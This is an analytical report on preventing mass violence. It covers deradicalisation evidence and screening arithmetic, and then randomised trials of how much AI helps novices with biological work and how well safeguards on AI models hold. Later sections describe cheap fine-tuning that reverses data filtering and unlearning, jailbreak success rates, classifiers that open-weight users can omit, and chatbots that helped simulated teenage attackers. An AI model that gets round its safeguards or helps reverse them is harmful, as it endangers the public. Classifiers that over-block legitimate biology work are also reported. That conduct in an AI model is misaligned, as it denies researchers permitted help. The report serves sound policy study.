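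Nobody has shown convincingly how well these programmes work. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed programmes that assess each person and then draw up an individual plan. The review searched for studies in seven languages and found 47 on how the programmes operate, but none rigorous enough to show whether the programmes reduce violence. A later article about the same review, *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, still says there are no robust impact evaluations. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, which covers people already involved in extremism, also says that the effectiveness of current practice is not clearly established.

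The literature is large, but little of it is strong. *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation*, from the British security research centre CREST, screened more than 83,000 documents and selected 29 for full analysis after a quality review. The need for better evidence is growing, because *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) reports that more young people are coming into contact with the counter-terrorism system.

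Most evaluations lack a comparison group, partly for ethical reasons. An official who leaves a dangerous person without help for the sake of a trial will be held responsible if that person then kills someone. Security services also guard their data, and researchers disagree about what counts as success.

Another obstacle is the small number of people who are convicted and then reoffend. In 2020 Thomas Renard reported that fewer than 5 per cent of more than 500 people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium had returned to terrorism. A programme with no effect could therefore report a 95 per cent success rate. A trial would need about 1,800 people to have a good chance of detecting a cut from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. That is several times as many as Belgium had convicted in three decades.

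In the Liberian trial, men who got neither therapy nor cash reported 5.7 thefts and robberies per fortnight at the start and 1.8 a year later. The researchers think they had recruited many of the men at a low point in their lives. If evaluators had only compared treated men before and after the programme, they would have wrongly credited it with this entire fall of about two thirds.

A few studies of extremists have comparison groups. David Webber and colleagues reported in 2018 that extremism declined more among detained members of the Tamil Tigers, a defeated separatist army in Sri Lanka, who went through a full rehabilitation programme than among those who went through a minimal one. But the detainees were not randomly assigned to the programmes, and people in custody have good reason to give the answers their captors want.

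### Poverty, education and grievance

The evidence that poverty or poor schooling causes terrorism, and so that ordinary social policy could reduce it, is weaker than many people expect. In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 dead fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah with other Lebanese of similar age. The fighters were less likely to come from poor families (28 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of the others) and more likely to have at least some secondary education (47 per cent, compared with 38 per cent).

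Hardship may still matter, because terrorist groups choose whom to use. If many people volunteer, a commander will prefer the most capable, who tend to be better educated. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found in 2012 that when Palestinian unemployment was high, suicide attackers were better educated and struck more important targets. A bad economy may therefore make attackers more capable even if it does not make attacks more frequent.

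Political grievances may matter more than poverty. In a 2011 comparison of countries, James Piazza found more domestic terrorism where minorities faced economic discrimination, though such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of discrimination from that of other differences between the countries. But *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which personality and psychological traits explained more of the differences in individual radicalisation than social background did.

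Skill and extremism can also go together. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that more than two in five of the university-educated Islamist extremists whose subject they could identify had studied engineering. This counts against the view that people able to carry out a complicated attack have too much to lose to attempt one.

Randomised trials have tested whether jobs or money make recruitment less attractive. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan studied more than 1,000 men, many of them former fighters. A charity offered farm training and supplies to about half of them, chosen at random. About a year after the programme ended, the men who had been offered this help spent less time on illegal work than the others and were less interested in fighting in a nearby war. Men still waiting for a promised payment stayed away from that war the most, probably because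 they would have lost the money by leaving.

In Afghanistan, Jason Lyall, Yang-Yang Zhou and Kosuke Imai tested job training and cash with 2,597 young people in Kandahar. Training alone had no clear effect on their attitudes to the government. Cash alone raised support for the government briefly, but support then fell. Training and cash together raised support for at least eight months. The study measured sympathies, not whether anyone joined the Taliban. Both trials took place in wars where armed groups needed many ordinary recruits, so they are much less informative about a lone attacker.

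### Talking people out of a belief

A chatbot can reach many more people than a mentor can. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory, while others talked to it about something unrelated. The debunking conversations lowered belief by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. About a quarter of the believers came to doubt the theory.

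The method works partly because the model can answer the particular evidence a believer finds persuasive. The conversations also made people more willing to challenge other believers and ignore accounts that promoted conspiracies. But these were stated intentions, the participants were not violent extremists, and no trial has shown that such a conversation prevents an attack.

Beliefs and behaviour are only loosely linked. Most people with radical views never attack anyone, and people can change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. In 2009 the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported a randomised trial in Rwanda of a radio drama about reconciliation. The drama changed listeners' sense of what other people considered acceptable, and some of their behaviour, but it barely changed their personal beliefs.

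Conversation can also spread false beliefs. In 2026 Costello and others reported that an AI model instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory was about as persuasive as one instructed to argue against it. Chatbots have also occasionally encouraged a would-be attacker. AI persuasion is therefore promising as a treatment only if the people who most need it talk to a model designed to help them, but someone looking for approval can choose a different one.

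### Finding 100 people among 100 million

A treatment for dangerous people is of little use if nobody knows who they are. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 100 million would commit a mass killing if they could. Suppose also that a test identifies 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 90 of the 100, but also about a million other people, so only about one flagged person in 11,000 would be dangerous.

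| Specificity | Dangerous people found | False alarms | Dangerous share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 99.99% | 90 | About 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 99.9999% | 90 | About 100 | Nearly half |

Existing tools probably fall far short of even the first row. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found 20 studies of six tools for assessing the risk of violent extremism. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. The tool with the best results could distinguish attackers from others fairly well in hindsight, but a researcher who already knows the outcome may score a case differently. In one of the two studies done in real working conditions, assessors agreed with each other less than researchers usually do.

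The figure of 100 is invented, but the real number is surely small. Nowrasteh (2026) calls terrorism "a small and vastly overstated threat" in *Politically Motivated Killers*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute of terrorist murders in the United States since 1975. The historical record supports him at least on how rare such killers are.

If investigators spent ten hours on each of the million people, the work would occupy more than 5,000 full-time staff for a year. False alarms would also put many innocent people under surveillance or lose them their jobs, and some might become hostile to the state as a result.

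A broad programme avoids this problem because it does not have to identify anyone. A school course on handling anger does little harm to a child who would never have hurt anybody, and may do them some good. But it is an expensive way to stop very rare killers. If the million flagged people all took a programme costing $2,000 each, about the upper limit of what Becoming a Man cost per boy, the bill would be $2 billion, or about $22 million for each of the 90 dangerous people it reached. The programme would have to prevent enough ordinary violence to justify most of that cost. It may do so in poor parts of Chicago, where Heller and colleagues estimate that the reduction in crime was worth at least five times what the earlier trial cost, but the return would be much lower among people who rarely commit crimes.

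A specific warning also makes the search much easier. Suppose friends, teachers and colleagues report 10,000 people who have talked about killing, and 50 of the 100 dangerous people are among them. The same test would find 45 of those 50 and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly one in three of the people it flagged would be dangerous. It would miss the 50 dangerous people whom nobody reported, but investigators could realistically follow up everyone it flagged.

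### Threat assessment

A typical threat assessment team includes police officers, mental-health staff and, in a school, teachers or administrators. When someone reports a threat or worrying behaviour, the team talks to the person and to people who know him, and looks for signs of preparation, such as an attempt to get a weapon. Many people who make threats have no intention of carrying them out, so the team mainly tries to judge whether this person is moving towards an attack. It may then arrange treatment, settle a dispute, remove weapons, keep in touch with the person or call for an arrest. The approach therefore combines treating causes with restricting means.

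Bryan Vossekuil and colleagues studied 37 American school attacks for the Secret Service and the Department of Education. In 81 per cent of cases, at least one other person had known about the attacker's idea or plan beforehand. They found no useful profile of a school attacker. The study did not count how often pupils talk about an attack but never carry one out, so it cannot show how reliably such talk predicts an attack.

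Dewey Cornell and colleagues ran a randomised trial of threat assessment in 40 schools in Virginia. Among 201 pupils who had made threats, those in schools using threat assessment were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show whether threat assessment prevents shootings.

A British unit that assesses people fixated on politicians and the royal family uses psychiatric care even more directly. David James and colleagues reported that 86 of 100 people the unit had assessed had a psychotic illness and that 57 went into hospital. Treatment probably helped many of them, but the report had no comparison group, and most of these people would never have attacked anyone.

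Reporting someone helps only if the team acts on the report. Before a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, teachers referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of extremism. A government review later concluded that officials had closed his case too early, partly because they gave too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. Counter-terrorism programmes and psychiatric services can both easily miss someone who wants to kill for no particular cause.

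### Malevolent leaders and fanatical movements

Some proposals focus on the people who could do the most damage. Althaus and Baumann argue that callous, power-hungry and sadistic traits vary in degree across the population, and that people with extreme levels of them are more likely both to seek power and to support violent ideologies. These traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, which makes them hard to change. The evidence that they cause atrocities is suggestive at best. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that biographers may look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who killed millions than in one who did not.

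Screening makes more sense for candidates for high office than for the whole population. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent. A test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity would correctly flag nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so nearly half of those flagged would be malevolent. But no test that accurate exists, and whoever ran one could use it to exclude rivals, which is a serious danger when the purpose is to keep tyrants out of power.

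A more distant proposal is to select against psychopathic and sadistic traits if parents ever use genetic enhancement to have highly intelligent children. This would directly treat a cause of the intention to harm others, but it could not change anyone alive today. Althaus and Baumann themselves urge extreme caution.

Althaus is more hopeful about change in later work with others on ideological fanaticism. In their account, certainty, hatred and a readiness to use any means are most dangerous in combination, so in principle weakening any one should reduce the danger. Someone who starts to doubt the doctrine may still hate the enemy but has less reason to die for the cause. They also think that many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning, and that many of them can change.

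### Do broad programmes reach the people who matter?

Broad programmes may change many people without reaching the few who cause most of the deaths from mass violence. Althaus and his co-authors counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68 per cent of the deaths. A programme that reduced assaults in a city by a fifth would be a great success, but it would not have prevented Stalin's mass killings.

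The Monrovia trial is partial evidence against this objection, because the men with the worst records benefited most. But those men were thieves and street fighters who had agreed to take part. A man who believes his planned massacre is right has no reason to enrol, and neither does a leader who enjoys cruelty.

Dangerous leaders depend on other people. Hitler could not have carried out the Holocaust without officials, soldiers and millions of supporters. Smaller groups need money, hiding places and members who keep quiet. If fewer people sympathise with a movement, it has fewer potential recruits, and its members are more likely to know someone who would report them. A jobs programme or a campaign against hatred may therefore make a leader less dangerous even if he never changes his mind.

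However, a movement can become more violent as it shrinks. Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow found that political violence in Italy grew around 1970 as mass protest declined and small groups competed for the activists who remained. Moderate supporters may be both the easiest to win over and the ones who restrain the rest.

This reply is also weaker when someone acts alone. He may have absorbed an ideology from others, so a smaller movement could still make him less likely to intend harm. But once he intends it, he needs few supporters, especially if he can get expert help from an AI system.

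## Randomised trials of how much AI helps a novice

The value of restricting AI depends on uplift, the advantage that AI gives over other tools. Researchers estimate uplift by giving similar people different tools and comparing how well they do.

### Compared with what?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance with ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and 5 means people did five times as well. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning. They recommend testing people without AI, people with AI, and the AI on its own. Testing the AI alone helps show whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's answers. No ethical trial can ask people to make a weapon, so researchers use safer tasks that need similar skills.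 It is uncertain how well results on these tasks predict people's ability to make a weapon.

Developers disagree about the baseline. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead assesses marginal risk, which is the risk a new open-weight model adds to that already posed by models anyone can download. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release decision, because withholding a model prevents nothing if an attacker can get an equally good one elsewhere.

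Across an industry, though, small marginal risks can add up to a large change. If each of ten successive models gives 10 per cent more help than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total help has risen to 2.6 times its starting level. A fixed baseline such as 2023 would show that growth, but not how much any one company could prevent by holding back.

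### Trials with 2026 models

To help judge marginal risk, Reflection AI ran a trial comparing a pre-release version of its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model they were given. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

The ten people with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points, and the ten with Beam averaged 0.4. Most of the difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been 1.1. Eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero.

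Reflection AI concludes that Beam adds no material risk to what open models already pose, and that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial weakly supports the first conclusion and hardly supports the second. No group had only the internet, so the trial could not measure uplift over ordinary tools. Ten people are also too few to dismiss the one high score. With one user in ten scoring that high, the true share of users who would do so could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a small share could matter, because a few capable attackers may account for most of the risk.

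The gap between the two models may come from refusals as well as chance. In Reflection AI's other tests, Beam and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens (61 and 60 per cent), but Beam refused 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 at most 36 per cent. Refusals offer less protection in an open-weight model, because users can alter it.

Anthropic has mostly tested people with more training. In one trial for the April card, biologists with PhDs wrote laboratory plans for producing a difficult virus, and graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used an earlier model. A plan with the average number of errors would still fail, but the average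 doesn't show whether anyone wrote a plan with none. The control group had the lowest average score, and Mythos Preview working on its own had the highest.

In a second trial, people with PhDs tried to devise a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings. But specialists who worked with the model consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have. If so, people with some training will become more dangerous first, and trials of complete novices will detect the change late.

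Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an exercise in which small teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest considerable uplift, but the exercise could not measure it because no team worked without the model.

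Both leading American companies now assume, as a precaution, that their models provide substantial uplift. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats its models as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company bases such judgements on expert opinion, automated tests and trials, and says it may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

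The main evidence on novices working in a real laboratory still comes from mid-2025 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also relies on this evidence.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of the trial's senior authors writes in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

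For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial came close to measuring the most help the models could give.

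The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to help them. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

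| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. A real attacker would have no eight-week deadline. With more time, the people who had got further might have finished, or they might have stayed stuck at the same hard step as everyone else.

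The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and chemicals to use, and novices could not easily tell. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but its requests were not correct more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the work carefully by hand. Heavier AI users did not do significantly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to make this comparison. Anthropic noticed a similar problem a year later, when users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors and others carried them into later work.

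During the trial, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. This is a reason to be wary of the judgement of the seven participants in Anthropic's exercise who thought they could not have done their task without the model.

In the internet group, 55 per cent of the novices also managed to grow cells, which biologists had long assumed takes a mentor. They learned from search engines and videos, so no restriction on AI would stop them.

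### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance had a large influence on the main result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The interval in the first row of the table includes effects ranging from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. By a rough calculation, it would have needed at least 500 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers in this position to test whether the effect is small enough to be safe, instead of reporting that they found no significant difference.

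The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect. A fivefold uplift would have meant about 25 completions in the AI group, but there were four. Vaccaro and colleagues give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fivefold uplift as an example of a proper standard for a trial, and this one was probably big enough to meet it.

Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. That would have been about 21 people in the AI group, but only four finished, and chance alone would almost never produce so large a shortfall. The experts had therefore underestimated how hard the work is. They had also expected AI to slightly more than double the completion rate, which is still inside the trial's interval, so they may or may not have been wrong about how much AI helps.

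The pooled estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data by combining all five tasks, including two outside the core. Hong and colleagues put the probability of any benefit at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The estimate of 1.42 is for one typical task; for the core sequence, the same statistical model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Multiplying 1.42 across the three core stages would give 2.9, but that would be valid only if the stages were independent, which they were not.

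These rates do not estimate an attacker's chances of success. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project. On the other hand, a committed attacker might try harder than the participants, who were paid volunteers free to quit. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

### Four times as accurate at a computer

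A study published in the same month seems to contradict the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) for novices with AI as for those with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, so those with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate.

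The study was smaller and less strictly randomised than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who could program, usually did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Even so, an effect this large on seven of eight sets of tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

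Both results can be true because a computer task ends with an answer, which the model can supply. On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than novices did with AI, so people often made the result worse by overruling the model or asking it the wrong things. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the procedure by hand, notice what has gone wrong and repeat it. The September review also infers that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work.

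AI may help most with finding and combining information, and so add little once a person has the right document. The result of one task, where AI made no difference, is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that contained the key method, and the group without AI scored 58 per cent while the group with AI scored 53 per cent. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

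The models in both studies are now old. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, novices in Zhang's study scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it, while experts scored 31 per cent. When Reflection AI ran a 2026 version of that test, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48 and 61 per cent on their own. The questions were not identical, but AI very probably now helps novices more with tasks done at a computer, and anyone can download models that give this help.

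Uplift in the laboratory may have grown as well, but it would be unwise to calculate it from test scores. In 2025, a model that outscored nearly all virologists on a test gave novices no detectable advantage in completing the laboratory work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a model's benchmark results, to avoid repeating a slow trial for every release. This would first require several more laboratory trials to test whether scores and uplift rise together, and Reflection AI says its own trials are at an early stage.

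### A minor pesticide or a major one

The pesticide bans give a way to judge these numbers. A ban could reduce suicides far more in Sri Lanka than in Taiwan, because a much larger share of Sri Lanka's suicides involved pesticides.

How much a restriction on AI can reduce risk likewise depends on AI's share of that risk. If AI multiplies every attacker's chance of success by U, and attackers who lose access to it carry on with other tools, a complete restriction removes 1 − 1/U of the risk. This is the earlier formula for method substitution when nobody gives up and the replacement is 1/U as deadly.

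| Uplift (U) | Most that a restriction could remove | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 12% | Pesticides' share of suicides in Taiwan |
| 1.42 | 30% | Pooled estimate from the laboratory trial |
| 2.62 | 62% | Top of that estimate's interval |
| 5 | 80% | Pesticides' share of suicides in Sri Lanka |

The laboratory evidence places mid-2025 AI somewhere between the two countries, and AI may have added nothing. It would be comparable to the Sri Lankan pesticides if its uplift for the whole attack were about fivefold. The fourfold gain on computer tasks does not show that AI is close to that level, because better answers help only to the extent that ignorance was the obstacle. If half of all attackers would have got the planning right anyway, perfect advice could at most double the number who get past that stage.

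Forecasters seem to agree that laboratory uplift would only partly carry over to the risk of an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If AI caused that whole increase, it would account for half of the resulting risk, compared with the 80 per cent in the table.

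A ratio also doesn't measure how large the risk was to begin with. In the earlier example, a biological attack would kill 100,000 people, and the attacker would otherwise kill 1.3 people by conventional means. If his unaided chance of success is one in a million, pushing him towards the conventional attack saves lives only if AI multiplies that chance by more than 13. If his unaided chance is one in 10,000, an uplift of 1.42 adds about four expected deaths to every attempt. Trials with volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory cannot show which of these chances is closer to the truth, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would not settle how much a restriction is worth.

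## Restrictions on AI models and how well they hold

A developer can restrict an AI model at several points, from choosing its training text to deciding who may use it. Suppliers can also refuse to sell an attacker the physical materials that no model can provide. The table lists these restrictions in the order they take effect.

| Restriction | What it blocks | Legitimate use lost | Closest public-health counterpart |
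|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Learning about a dangerous subject | Honest work on that subject | Less toxic product, such as natural gas in kitchens |
| Removing knowledge after training | Use of what the model has learned | The same, and sometimes work on related subjects | Less toxic product, such as the tamper-resistant OxyContin pill |
| Training the model to refuse | Answers to requests that look harmful | Honest questions that look suspicious | Low barrier at one site |
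| Screening requests and answers | Harmful and borderline exchanges | Many borderline questions | Higher barrier at one site |
| Verifying users | Advanced help for people without credentials | Work by people nobody can vouch for | Pesticide licence |
| Withholding model weights | Private copies that anyone can alter | Independent research and adaptation | Ban on one company's product |
| Controlling physical inputs | Materials for a weapon | Some delayed or refused orders | Licence or ban that covers every seller |

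### Filtering the training data

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text. If developers remove the dangerous material before training, the model should never learn it, and anyone who downloads the model gets a copy without that knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main controlled test of filtering training data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. A gentler one used a second program to keep harmless documents in the data for the last part of training. This two-step filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

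The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and their performance on general subjects did not noticeably decline. The test used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Its original multiple-choice version also needed some cleaning up, because anyone who always chose the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

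That is a large improvement, but it offers less protection than it seems to. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attack would cost less than $100. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of text and some skill in training models, which are probably bigger obstacles than the money.

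A finer filter can remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was trained on the filtered data and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size.

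The experiment also shows that a good filter prevents legitimate uses. A model that has learned no medicine is useless to a doctor, and one that has learned no virology would be equally useless to a vaccine developer.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. Biologists use such models in research, and developers usually release them with open weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on data that included viral proteins and others on data filtered to remove them. Larger models were better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. The filtered models gained 36 per cent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins (interval 13 to 60 per cent), and 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

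Most of the average loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. Further training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and, by a rough calculation, took less than 0.5% of the computing used in the original training. Someone with a downloaded model and the right data can therefore undo a filter, whereas a British household could not put carbon monoxide back into its gas supply.

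Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using documents that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, says that filtering training data shows promise and seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrow kinds of behaviour. It also lists practical problems, such as filtering errors and the many languages on the internet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the more basic problem that models can sometimes infer facts their training data never state. If a model can reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless biology, a filter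 would have to remove much more, and that would hurt a larger number of honest users.

### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can try to suppress what a trained model knows about a subject, a technique called unlearning. It costs far less than training a new model, but it can damage abilities the developer wanted to keep, and it is easy to reverse. An interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples was enough to reverse it. Rathi and Radford found their filter ten times as resistant to such training as a leading unlearning method.

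O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. At first it worked about as well as filtering, and it also stopped the model from using passages that the user supplied, which filtering cannot do. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. A company that trained the model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

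Models with both safeguards resisted most attacks better than models with either one. Even so, one combined attack defeated every version.

Unlearning, like Purdue's reformulated OxyContin pill, leaves the dangerous content inside and only makes it harder to reach. The pill was the better safeguard, since misuse of OxyContin fell.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, and the training rewards the answers they prefer. Developers then write requests meant to trick the model and train it to refuse those as well. The model keeps its knowledge, so this training works only if the model recognises that a request is harmful. A model that is too cautious also refuses legitimate requests from novelists, historians and worried parents.

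On 11 March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who were planning attacks such as school shootings and synagogue bombings. They used 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

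The Taipei Times reported that eight of the ten chatbots assisted the mock attackers in more than half of their responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

These results are good evidence that chatbots did not reliably refuse dangerous requests in late 2025, even when the danger was obvious. They are not evidence of uplift, because the researchers did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, and much of the advice concerned targets and ordinary weapons. The test also provides little evidence about catastrophic misuse, against which developers have built stronger safeguards.

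CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the risk "entirely preventable", since Claude had shown that a chatbot can refuse. Each chatbot could be made to refuse, but one company's refusals protect very few people while chatbots that will help are easy to reach. If two of the ten always refused and the other eight always helped, someone who tried two at random would have only a 1 in 45 chance of being refused by both.

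A safeguard that blocks most single attempts can also fail against a user who keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 50 succeeded would be about 97 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and on a company's own service each failure gives the company another chance to notice and close the account.

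Those figures come from developers' own tests of models released up to mid-2025. The success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Screening requests and answers

Many companies add classifiers to block dangerous exchanges and must decide how strict to make them. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

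When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted almost every question about biology to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company retrained the classifier in August, and in its tests the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85 per cent. The change mostly helped people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The classifier continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

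Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure for how many it misses. Outsiders know roughly how much honest use the change restored, but not whether it weakened protection, or by how much.

Developers usually combine classifiers with refusal training and later checks for suspicious accounts. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten, only one in 1,000 gets through all three when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same requests. Real safeguards probably fall between these two cases, because a request that seems innocent enough to get past refusal training is likely to get past a classifier too.

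A classifier, like a barrier on a bridge, protects only the place where it is installed. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

### Verifying users

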